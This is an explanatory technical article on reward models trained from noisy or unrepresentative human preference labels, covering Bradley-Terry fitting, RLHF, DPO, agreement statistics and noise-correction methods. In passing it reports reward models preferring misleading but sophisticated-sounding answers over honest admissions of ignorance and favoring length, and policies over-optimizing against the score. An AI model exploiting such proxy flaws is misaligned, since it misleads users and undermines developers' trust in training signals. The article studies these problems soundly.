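# Reliability of reward models trained on noisy, inconsistent or unrepresentative human feedback

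## How a reward model is learned from human comparisons

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's responses, and the scores are meant to predict which responses people prefer. Developers use one when nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but most people can tell a better answer from a worse one. They pay people, called labelers, to compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, fit the reward model to those choices, and then train the AI system to produce responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

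Labelers misread things, change their minds and disagree with one another, and they are rarely representative of the people the finished system will affect. A reward model's scores may still be trustworthy, depending on what kinds of mistakes the comparisons contain and what the developer wants to use the scores for.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues introduced the modern version of the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on the judgments of contractors, who watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one. Each judgment took three to five seconds, and each task took between half an hour and five hours of human time. OpenAI then applied the method to text. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used it to train models to summarize Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*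 (2020), and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to build InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

As of 2025, developers still used human comparisons either to fit a separate reward model or to train the AI system directly, according to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025). Preference labels now come from other AI models as well as human annotators, as *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) notes. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) describes popular public datasets in which models both wrote and ranked the responses, and an opposing trend toward smaller datasets that several people label carefully.

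### From one comparison to a score

Stiennon and colleagues print one comparison that is worth following all the way through. A woman writes to Reddit's wedding-planning forum that she dreads shopping for a dress. Her mother left when she was 14, and she fears she will burst into tears in front of her future mother-in-law. She also has trouble with her bridal party. Summary A has her doubting whether to try on dresses and whether her bridal party can get things done. Summary B mentions only the fear of crying and giving offence. The researchers judged A inaccurate, since she never says she has doubts about trying on dresses, and B accurate but too narrow. Four labelers chose A and three chose B. (The researchers picked this pair out of ten because it was hard.)

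The training set contains only the prompt $x$, the winning response $y_w$ and the losing response $y_l$. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison to get through more of them, so a typical entry would record which response won but not whether other labelers would have disagreed.

To turn such records into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores relate to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

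$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a labeler prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $r$ is the score. This probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. With a gap of zero, the labeler is equally likely to prefer either response. With a gap of 1.39, the odds are $e^{1.39}$, or about four to one, so the labeler prefers the higher-scoring response 80% of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

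Training then searches for the scores under which the recorded choices were most probable. It does so by minimizing this loss over the dataset $D$:

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

If the model currently scores A 1.39 above B, it predicts that the labeler will choose A with probability 0.8. The loss on this comparison is $-\log 0.8$, about 0.22, if the labeler chose A, and $-\log 0.2$, about 1.61, if the labeler chose B. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score gap is proportional to the probability the model gave to the outcome that didn't happen, so it is four times as large for the unexpected label as for the expected one (0.8 against 0.2). This helps correct the model's wrong predictions, but it also means that a single misclick on an easy pair affects the score gap more than a correct label does.

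If many people judge the same pair and 80% choose A, the loss is lowest when the gap is about 1.39. For the wedding post, four votes against three give a gap of $\log(4/3)$, about 0.29. The gap is the same whether all seven people find the summaries nearly equal or four firmly want coverage and three firmly want accuracy. When divided labelers compare many responses, the scores follow a voting rule, the Borda count, rather than any one person's preferences.

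Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so the comparisons cannot set a zero point. They also give no direct evidence on whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another. Ouyang et al. and Stiennon et al. both shift the scores so that human-written responses average zero. The formula also implies that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap between two scores grows. Christiano et al. did not believe this was true of real people, so they assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which keeps the predicted probability of choosing either response at or below 95%.

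In practice the reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number. Ouyang and colleagues trained one with 6 billion parameters on data from 33,000 prompts. To save time, they had each labeler rank four to nine responses at once, and nine ranked responses yield 36 pairs. When they shuffled those pairs into the data as separate judgments, the model overfitted after a single pass, so they kept the pairs from each ranking together. A dataset's count of comparisons can therefore overstate the number of independent human judgments it contains.

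### From the score to a trained policy

Researchers call the AI system in training a policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to responses. It usually starts as a copy of a model that has already learned from human-written examples, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training raises the expected score but charges for moving away from the start:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

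The last term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. Stiennon and colleagues include it to stop the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its responses close to those the reward model was trained on, the only region where there are grounds to trust the score. Their main runs set $\beta$ to 0.05. At that setting, a summary that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start receives a penalty of about 0.12, which is small next to a score gap of 1.39.

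Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known result, that the best policy for the objective above is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the score gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. Nobody can afford to compute $Z(x)$, which sums over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the gap between two scores for one prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that mentions the policy and nothing else:

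$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the reward-model loss with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the score. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with being simpler to implement and more stable to train. *Foundations of Large Language Models* also justifies it by the harm that a poorly trained reward model can do. Dropping the reward model removes only part of that risk, because DPO uses the same comparisons and the same assumption about how people choose. Rafailov and colleagues show that its updates give the most weight to pairs the policy currently ranks against the label. A wrong label on an easy pair therefore has the same outsized effect as in reward-model training,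 but acts on the policy directly.

The formula for $\pi^*$ also shows how sensitive the optimal policy is to the score. At $\beta=0.05$, a score advantage of 1.39 multiplies a response's relative probability by $e^{1.39/0.05}$, roughly a trillion. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but an error in the score can still matter without being large.

### Four things "reliable" can mean

Published evaluations of reward models mostly measure agreement with held-out labels, which is the share of new comparisons in which the model scores the labeler's choice higher. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models matched 69.6% of the held-out labelers' choices, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they were trained on. The models therefore generalized fairly well to new labelers, at least those hired through the same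 channels.

A reward model's probabilities can also be calibrated, meaning that when it gives one response an 80% chance of being preferred, labelers prefer that response 80% of the time. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, while those also trained on comparisons about harm were slightly underconfident. They claim this calibration only for responses like those in the training data, and only for people whom their crowdworkers represent well.

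Noisy labels can change a reward model's calibration while leaving most of its accuracy intact. Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets and retrained reward models of several sizes. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. The researchers call this "extremely noise invariant", which overstates the result for the model that lost a fifth of its accuracy. The predicted probabilities moved toward 50% because the flips shrank the gaps between scores, though they didn't reverse most of them. On one dataset the measured calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086, presumably because the model trained on the original labels had been overconfident.

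A reward model ranks correctly when it gives the better response the higher score, whatever the labelers said. Held-out labels can't test this where they are wrong, so researchers need an independent standard. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small improvements to summaries, then checked whether the larger of their two main reward models scored the improved version higher. It did so 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% of the time that a separate group of human judges preferred the improved version. When the improvement made the summary shorter, the rates were only 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for humans, because the model had learned to favor longer summaries. Bai and colleagues tested a reward model on a separate evaluation of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and it scored 86%. In each of its three confident errors, it ranked a sophisticated-sounding but misleading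 answer above an honest admission of ignorance.

Developers ultimately want a reward model that gives good results when a policy trains on its score. This standard is the hardest to meet, because training pushes the policy toward high-scoring responses, which differ from those in the average test pair. Bai and colleagues report that the reward model's accuracy drops when both responses in a pair score highly, as a well-trained policy's responses usually do. Stiennon and colleagues found that training harder against the score at first improved the summaries and then made them worse, an effect known as over-optimization.

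Gao and colleagues measured the effect of bad labels by this last standard. They used a large trained model as a stand-in for true human preference, corrupted its labels at chosen rates, and trained policies on them with DPO. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising that rate by ten percentage points lowered the policy's win rate against the model it started from by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The setup differs too much from that of Shen and colleagues for a direct comparison, but a reassuring accuracy figure clearly does not guarantee a good policy.

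### How comparisons go wrong

In the wedding post example, suppose a labeler thinks B is better but clicks A by mistake. This is random error. It is independent of other people's mistakes and doesn't favour any kind of response, so extra labels tend to cancel it out. Where Stiennon and colleagues had enough overlapping labels, taking the majority of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

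Suppose instead that the labeler chooses summary A on Monday, then chooses B on Friday when the same two summaries are shown in the opposite order. This is within-person inconsistency, and it can have systematic causes, such as a habit of choosing whichever summary comes first.

Disagreement means that different labelers give different answers, by mistake or because they want different things. The actual vote of four to three may well be an example. The written instructions ranked capturing the essence of the post above accuracy but also stated that there were no hard rules for the trade-off, so a labeler could use them to defend choosing either A or B.

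An unrepresentative sample of labelers distorts the reward model even if every labeler is careful and consistent. Of the 21 labelers who answered a survey for Stiennon and colleagues, 45% were American, 30% were Filipino and none was 60 or older. Other people might judge the same comparisons quite differently. Most of the data can also come from a few people. When Bai and colleagues at Anthropic chose which crowdworkers to keep working with, roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data.

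Finally, suppose most labelers skim the post and miss that A attributes to the woman a doubt she never expressed. A wins six to one, and with seventy labelers it wins sixty to ten. This is shared error, and more labels only make the wrong answer look more certain. Bai and colleagues saw it in crowdworkers who had been told that lying isn't helpful but still often preferred responses with broken links, which they could have checked by clicking.

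### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two people give the same answer. It flatters easy or lopsided tasks, because people who answer blindly also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this in the case of two labelers:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When two people choose between two responses in random order, $p_e$ is about 0.5, so 73% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.46. If instead they label responses as harmful or harmless, and each labels one in ten harmful, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so 85% raw agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17. Krippendorff's alpha, $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, compares observed disagreement ($D_o$)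 with expected disagreement ($D_e$). It works with any number of labelers, allows missing answers, and on graded scales can treat a 6 against a 7 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 7.

The early RLHF projects reported raw agreement. The kappa values below are simple conversions that assume 50% agreement by chance.

| Who agreed with whom | Source | Raw agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
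| Labelers with each other, summaries | Stiennon and colleagues | 72% | 0.44 |
| Labelers with researchers, summaries | Stiennon and colleagues | 77% ± 2 | 0.54 |
| Researchers with each other, summaries | Stiennon and colleagues | 73% ± 4 | 0.46 |
| Training labelers with each other, instructions | Ouyang and colleagues | 72.6% ± 1.5 | 0.45 |
| Held-out labelers with each other, instructions | Ouyang and colleagues | 77.3% ± 1.3 | 0.55 |
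| Crowdworkers with researchers, dialogue | Bai and colleagues | about 63% | 0.26 |

Shen and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 76% for the summarization work. The closest headline figure in the original paper is 77%, for agreement between labelers and the researchers who trained them. Labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time.

Suppose every pair has a right answer and each labeler independently finds it with the same probability $q$. Two labelers then agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$. Under these assumptions, the InstructGPT agreement rate of 72.6% gives a $q$ of about 84%, so about 16% of labels are wrong, not 27%, and even a perfect reward model would match only 84% of single labels. This calculation doesn't apply if the labelers disagreed because they wanted different things. Shared errors also raise agreement, so a high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are good.

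Agreement rates also depend heavily on which pairs people see. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons in which either person was indifferent, which probably raises their rate. Their researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% after discussing the pairs. The increase after discussion suggests that much of the original disagreement came from oversight rather than taste, though some researchers may simply have deferred to their colleagues. Labelers agreed 70.8% of the time when comparing two summaries from the larger model before reinforcement learning, and 60.4% of the time, with a margin of error of about six points, when comparing two from the same-sized model after it. Better policies seem to produce pairs that people find harder to tell apart, and developers collect these harder pairs when they gather new comparisons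 from their latest policy.

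## Random labeling errors

Suppose that a share $p$ of labelers prefer response A to response B, and that each label then has the same chance of landing on the wrong response, whatever the pair and whoever the labeler. Call that chance the flip rate, $\varepsilon$. A can win a label in two ways: the labeler prefers A and the label survives, or the labeler prefers B and the label flips. The share of recorded labels that favor A is therefore

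$$q=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

If 80% of labelers prefer A to B and each label has a 30% chance of being flipped, the recorded share preferring A is $0.3+0.4\times0.8=0.62$. The score gap that fits this share is $\log(0.62/0.38)$, or 0.49, down from 1.39 without flips.

Suppose a fraction $p$ of annotators prefer response A, and each label is flipped at random with probability $\varepsilon$. The expected fraction of labels recorded for A, $q$, then satisfies $q-\tfrac12=(1-2\varepsilon)(p-\tfrac12)$. While the flip rate is below one half, the multiplier $1-2\varepsilon$ is positive, so the recorded majority matches the true majority. At exactly one half, every pair looks like a tie, and above one half, the minority's choice wins.

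Flips mainly increase the amount of data needed. In the example, they shrink A's lead over an even split from 30 percentage points to 12. The number of labels needed to detect a lead grows roughly with the inverse square of its size, so flips multiply it by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which is 6.25 here. A majority vote of seven labels picks A more than 95% of the time when there are no flips, but reaching the same confidence with 30% flips takes about 45 labels.

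In practice, developers rely on training to pool labels across pairs instead of buying 45 labels for one pair. Thousands of similar pairs influence the same parameters, so their independent errors tend to cancel. This works only while the model learns what the pairs have in common. A large enough model can also memorize individual labels, including the wrong ones.

Flips also distort the scores in a way that simple rescaling can't undo. No recorded share can exceed $1-\varepsilon$, so at a 30% flip rate no recorded gap can exceed $\log(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85. A response that 99% of labelers prefer has a true gap of 4.60 but a recorded gap of 0.83. Its true gap is more than three times that of a response that 80% prefer, but its recorded gap is less than twice as large.

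This shrinking of score gaps can even change the ranking when labelers compare responses against different alternatives. Suppose response A's true score is 3 points above D's, B's is 1.39 above C's, and C's is 1.39 above D's. B is then about 2.8 above D, just below A. Labelers compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D. If they flip 30% of labels at random, A's fitted lead over D shrinks to 0.76. The gaps between B and C and between C and D shrink to 0.49 each, which puts B 0.98 above D and therefore above A. This error disappears when labelers compare every pair of responses equally often, as when the InstructGPT labelers ranked a whole batch at once.

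### How much accuracy survives

The label-flipping experiment by Shen and colleagues (2024) from the previous section is the usual evidence that reward models tolerate flipped labels. The researchers trained reward models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters on four datasets: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, votes from the LMSYS chatbot arena, and PKU-SafeRLHF, which focuses on safety. They conclude that performance "remains unaffected" until 30 to 40% of the labels are flipped.

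Their own results at 30% are less reassuring. Fourteen of the sixteen model-dataset combinations kept at least 88% of their peak accuracy. The other two both involved the base version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which kept 84.9% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 78.9% on HH-RLHF. The chat version of the same model kept 92.7% on HH-RLHF, but it had already been through RLHF on part of that dataset, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

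Reporting accuracy as a share of its peak also understates the damage, because guessing scores 50%. The paper shows absolute accuracies only in plots, but the InstructGPT reward models reached about 70% on held-out labelers. If the peak here was also 70%, the worst-hit model, which kept 78.9% of it, scored 55% and lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. A model that kept 95% of that peak scored 66.5% and lost less than a fifth. If the peak was only 63%, the worst-hit model did no better than guessing.

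Shen and colleagues also tested the models on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons for evaluating reward models. Accuracy on its ordinary chat and safety questions barely changed until 40% of the training labels were flipped. On the harder chat questions and on reasoning, most of the models were already too weak for flipped labels to make a visible difference. So the evidence for robustness comes from fairly easy distinctions. The 30% of labels that were flipped also came on top of whatever errors the datasets already contained.

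The drop in calibration error after labels were flipped does not show that the model improved. The researchers point out that a predictor can get a calibration error of zero by always giving the average of the labels, which is 50% under their scoring, and flips push predictions toward 50%. In the worked example, 80% of people prefer A, but a model that fits the flipped labels perfectly gives A a 62% chance. The model is badly underconfident about people's preferences even though it is well calibrated to the labels.

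### How noisy real comparisons are

Whether random labeling errors matter in practice depends on how many labels are flipped in real datasets, and published estimates vary widely. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a program that looks for mislabeled examples, on five preference datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the samples in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, a dataset of preferences between Reddit replies.

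Cleanlab compares each label with the predictions of a trained classifier and flags labels to which the classifier gives a low probability. A flag can therefore result from a misclick, a close call, an unusual taste or a mistake by the classifier. Cleanlab often misses errors that most labelers make, because the classifier learns them too. UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI model, whose judgments may be predictable even when they are wrong.

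The format of the data probably explains part of the spread. HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF include ratings of individual responses. HH-RLHF records only which of two responses the labeler preferred, but the reward models of Pan and colleagues score one response at a time. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, more than in the largest dataset that Shen's team describes. This suggests that they split each comparison into a "good" response and a "bad" one. If Cleanlab analyzed the split data, a mediocre answer preferred to a terrible one would be labeled "good" and look like an error, even though the labeler made no mistake.

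Other ways of measuring noise in the same dataset give lower figures. Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its researchers about 63% of the time, which means that 37% of the crowdworkers' labels were wrong if the researchers were always right, or about 25% if both groups made mistakes independently and equally often. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) trained policies on HH-RLHF with assumed flip rates of 10, 20, 30 and 40%, and 10% gave the best accuracy on test labels.

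| What counts as an error in HH-RLHF | Share of labels or samples |
|---|---|
| Label that Cleanlab finds implausible (Pan and colleagues) | 39% |
| Label that differs from a researcher's, if researchers never err (Bai and colleagues) | 37% |
| The same, if researchers err as often as crowdworkers | about 25% |
| Flip rate that worked best in training (Chowdhury and colleagues) | 10%, the lowest value tried |

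Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) write in *RE-PO* that the share of corrupted or inconsistent pairs in modern datasets is "often between 20% and 40%". They cite Gao, Alon and Metzler for this range, whose experiments injected noise at chosen rates. The range also happens to match the rate at which labelers in the early RLHF projects disagreed with each other or with researchers, but disagreement isn't the same as error.

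A recorded share alone can't separate differences in taste from labeling errors. If 62% of labels favor A, it could be that 80% of people prefer A and 30% of labels are flipped, or that 62% prefer A and no labels are flipped. Collecting more labels from the same people only measures the 62% more precisely. Discussion can help separate the two, as it seems to have done for Stiennon and colleagues' researchers. Very lopsided pairs also help. If nobody could honestly prefer the losing response, every vote for it is a mistake, and the share of such votes estimates the flip rate.

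### Correcting for a known flip rate

A developer who knows the flip rate can run the formula backwards. With $p=(q-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, a recorded share of 0.62 becomes 0.8 again. But this needs the share of labels on each pair, and most pairs have only one label. Chowdhury and colleagues get round this by changing the loss so that it comes out right on average, one label at a time. They call the method robust DPO. Write $\ell_+$ for the ordinary loss on a pair as labeled and $\ell_-$ for the loss on the same pair with its label reversed. The corrected loss is

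$$\hat{\ell}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_+-\varepsilon\,\ell_-}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Suppose the model scores A 1.39 above B, and the labeler really does prefer A. The ordinary loss is 0.22 if the label is right and 1.61 if it has flipped. At a flip rate of $\varepsilon=0.3$, the corrected loss is $(0.7\times0.22-0.3\times1.61)/0.4$, about $-0.82$, for the right label and about 2.65 for the flipped one. The label is right 70% of the time, so the corrected loss averages $0.7\times(-0.82)+0.3\times2.65=0.22$, which is the ordinary loss on clean data. The average matches the clean loss for any pair and any scores, because the terms containing the flipped label's loss cancel and the clean loss is left multiplied by $(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2=1-2\varepsilon$, which equals the divisor.

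The corrected loss is right on average, but flipping a single label now changes it by 3.47 instead of 1.39. The correction therefore doesn't recover the lost information. Chowdhury and colleagues show that robust DPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons as ordinary DPO on clean data, the same factor as in the majority vote.

A second drawback of the correction is that it adds a constant $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, or 0.75 in the example, to the push from every label, right or wrong. In ordinary training, that push fades as the model's predicted probability for the label rises, and is down to 0.2 at 80%. On average the right labels outweigh the wrong ones, but a model that can memorize single labels could keep widening the gap on a flipped pair indefinitely, because the corrected loss has no lower bound. The theory rules this out by assuming bounded parameters,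 and it guarantees that the error shrinks to zero with more data only for a simple class of policies. For neural networks, part of the error bound remains however much data there is.

In the first test, GPT-2 continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier was used as a proxy for true preference. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear winner and then flipped 40% of the 10,000 training labels. After 1,000 steps, DPO reached an average reward of 0.88 and robust DPO reached 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. The researchers also trained policies on a separate reward model, which reached 0.94 when the reward model was fitted with the corrected loss and 0.78 when it was fitted with the ordinary loss. These gains are large, but the conditions were ideal because the errors were exactly the kind the method assumes and the researchers had set the error rate themselves.

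On HH-RLHF, where the true labeling error rate is unknown, the benefit was smaller. Policies trained from Llama 2 improved their win rate over the starting model by 51% with robust DPO and 46% with DPO. Cao and colleagues later found no such advantage on other data. With Llama 3, robust DPO won 37.3% of comparisons and DPO won 40.8%, and with a Mistral model the two were nearly equal. They were proposing a competing method, so they may have tuned robust DPO less carefully.

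Overestimating the flip rate can make the corrected loss favor an ever wider gap between the rewards of the two responses. If the true rate is 10%, a response with 80% support has a recorded share of 0.74. A developer who assumes a rate of 30% would compute a true share of $(0.74-0.3)/0.4=1.1$, which is impossible. Using the 39% figure for HH-RLHF would create this risk on most pairs if the real rate is closer to 10%.

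### Smoothing and flipping suspect labels

Label smoothing is simpler and safer. Its loss differs from the corrected one by a sign and a constant:

$$\bar{\ell}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_++\varepsilon\,\ell_-$$

The model now gets the lowest loss on a single label by predicting it with probability $1-\varepsilon$ instead of certainty. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the best score gap for that label is $\log 9$, about 2.2, and training shrinks the gap if it grows larger. This limits the damage from memorizing a flipped label. The estimated flip rate doesn't have to be accurate, because a moderate error only makes the score gaps somewhat smaller or larger.

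Smoothing doesn't undo flips, though. It pulls the shares toward 50% a second time, by the same formula. With 30% flips and 30% smoothing, true support of 80% becomes a recorded 62% and then a fitted 55%, which gives a score gap of 0.19. The scores again keep the same order but are much closer together.

Smoothing had mixed results in experiments. On the film reviews, it lowered the average reward from 0.88 to 0.83 with DPO, but raised it from 0.78 to 0.87 when the researchers trained a separate reward model first. Cao and colleagues tried smoothing with four ways of training a policy on comparisons. It gave one of them the best result of all on Llama 3, but lowered another's scores by more than three points. A developer could reasonably use smoothing as a precaution, without expecting a reliable gain.

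A bolder option is to look for the bad labels and reverse or discard them. Chowdhury and colleagues mention earlier reward-model research that reversed some suspect labels, but they didn't compare it with their own method. Reversing a label reduces the expected number of errors only if that label is more likely wrong than right. Discarding suspect labels is more cautious, but it also removes some correct ones.

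The hard part is deciding which labels are suspect. The usual method is to train a model on the same data and flag labels that contradict its confident predictions. This assumes that the model is right more often than the labeler when they disagree, which is probably true when the labeler misclicked. But Bai and colleagues' reward model was also confident when it ranked misleading answers above honest ones. A correct label on such a pair would look like noise, and reversing it would remove the evidence most likely to correct the model.

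### Estimating each labeler's reliability

RE-PO, a method by Cao and colleagues, estimates the probability that each label is correct instead of deciding whether to keep or flip it. It also estimates each labeler's reliability $\eta$, the share of that person's labels that are right. It would be easy to see who makes mistakes given good preference predictions, but the preferences are easier to learn when the labelers' reliabilities are known. RE-PO therefore uses expectation-maximization, a standard procedure for such cases, which starts with a guess at both the preferences and the reliabilities and improves them in turn. Statisticians have used this procedure to estimate observers' error rates since the 1970s.

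Let $p$ now be the model's probability that the recorded winner is truly better. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the label is correct is

$$w=\frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta+(1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

Suppose a labeler has a reliability of 0.9, the researchers' starting value for every labeler, and chooses a response that the model gives only a 20% chance of being better. Then $w=0.18/(0.18+0.08)=0.69$, so the label counts as probably right despite the model's low estimate. If the labeler's reliability were 0.7, $w$ would be $0.14/(0.14+0.24)=0.37$, and the label would count as probably wrong. If a labeler with a reliability of 0.9 chose a response that the model gives an 80% chance of being better, $w$ would be 0.97.

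Training then minimizes $-w\log p-(1-w)\log(1-p)$, so a label with $w$ below one half pulls the scores toward the response the labeler rejected. Each labeler's new reliability is the average $w$ over their labels. A labeler who starts at 0.9 and contradicts an 80% prediction on half their labels drops to 0.83 after one round, then to 0.75 after the next if the model's predictions stay the same. The update can't distinguish a careless labeler from a careful one with minority preferences.

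Some of the labels that RE-PO rates as unlikely to be correct look wrong. In one example, the response was supposed to give the topic of a text as a single number and nothing else. Both responses begin with the right number, 13. The response labeled worse then adds a sentence of explanation, while the one labeled better makes up a series of further questions and answers them, several incorrectly. RE-PO estimated a 3.7% chance that this label was correct.

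Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliabilities converge to their true values if the model is perfectly calibrated to the true preferences. This condition assumes most of what the procedure is supposed to learn. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could make wrong labels look trustworthy. In a more practical check, they added known amounts of noise to copies of UltraFeedback, one copy per simulated labeler, and the estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones. The added errors were random, so the check provides little evidence about other kinds of error.

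Their best-known result is on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model compares a system's answers with reference answers. RE-PO raised the length-adjusted win rate of a DPO-trained Mistral model from 28.5% to 35.5%. The size of the gain depended on the starting estimate of reliability. An estimate of 0.9 produced the 35.5% score, while 0.99, 0.75 and 0.55 produced scores between 30.9% and 31.4%, a gain of two to three points. The datasets didn't record who labeled what, so the researchers treated all the labels as the work of one person. The results therefore test how well RE-PO weights individual labels, not whether it can tell reliable labelers from unreliable ones.

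A smaller experiment tested RE-PO on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 identified people compared responses. Training with RE-PO instead of DPO raised the adjusted win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama 3, and a second judge model gave similar gains. RE-PO estimated reliabilities near 1 for most labelers and much lower ones for some. These gains are smaller than seven points but are better evidence for the method. They don't show how much of the improvement came from estimating each labeler's reliability separately, because the researchers didn't also run MultiPref with all the labelers treated as one.

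### Errors that depend on the pair

Mistakes are more likely on some pairs than on others, although everything so far has assumed they are equally likely. Even Stiennon and colleagues' researchers agreed less often on hard pairs than on easy ones. Shen and colleagues found that the two responses in an HH-RLHF pair are often much more alike than those in UltraFeedback, and they suspect that HH-RLHF has more errors to begin with. The Bradley-Terry model already predicts some extra disagreement on close pairs. The problem arises when mistakes become more likely for other reasons, such as length or technical content, on pairs where one response is clearly better to anyone who reads carefully.

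Suppose 80% of annotators truly prefer the better response in each of two pairs. One pair contains short answers, and 5% of its labels are flipped at random. The other contains long technical answers, and 40% of its labels are flipped. The better response then receives 77% of the recorded labels in the short pair and 56% in the technical pair, which produces fitted reward gaps of 1.21 and 0.24. The reward model still ranks both pairs correctly, but its reward for the better response is five times as large in the short pair as in the technical one. A policy trained on these scores therefore has less incentive to get the technical answer right.

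Correcting with a single flip rate makes this worse. Putting the two pairs' average rate, 22.5%, into the backwards formula gives 99% support on the short pair and 61% on the technical one. The gaps become 4.7 and 0.44, and the ratio between them rises from five to more than ten. Estimating the flip rate from lopsided pairs doesn't help, because people make the fewest mistakes on those pairs.

Since a recorded share can't separate taste from error on any one pair, methods for pair-dependent errors have to borrow information from other pairs. SelectiveRM, the method in the 2026 paper by Pan and colleagues, assumes that similar responses deserve similar scores. It works on ratings of single responses rather than comparisons. A frozen language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, an embedding, so that the distance between two lists measures how alike the texts are. For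 every labeled example $i$ and every model prediction $j$ the method then computes a matching cost:

$$C_{ij}=\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2+\ell(r_i,\hat r_j)$$

Here $z$ is the embedding, $r_i$ the recorded rating and $\hat r_j$ the predicted one. A match has a low cost when the texts are similar and the rating fits the prediction. Examples are paired with predictions by an algorithm for optimal transport, the problem of moving material between places at the least total cost. The algorithm has to match only a set fraction of them, so it leaves out those with the highest costs. If a response is rated harmful but the predictions for its close neighbors are all "harmless", it will probably have no low-cost match and so no influence on that training step.

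The researchers tested this method on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF by flipping labels in the training sets but not the test sets. Compared with ordinary training, it reduced the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063, from 0.120 to 0.107 and from 0.089 to 0.057, respectively. The best of fifteen existing methods for noisy labels came close, with errors of 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062. Most of the benefit came from leaving examples out, since a version that ignored text similarity but could still drop examples had errors of 0.065, 0.109 and 0.062.

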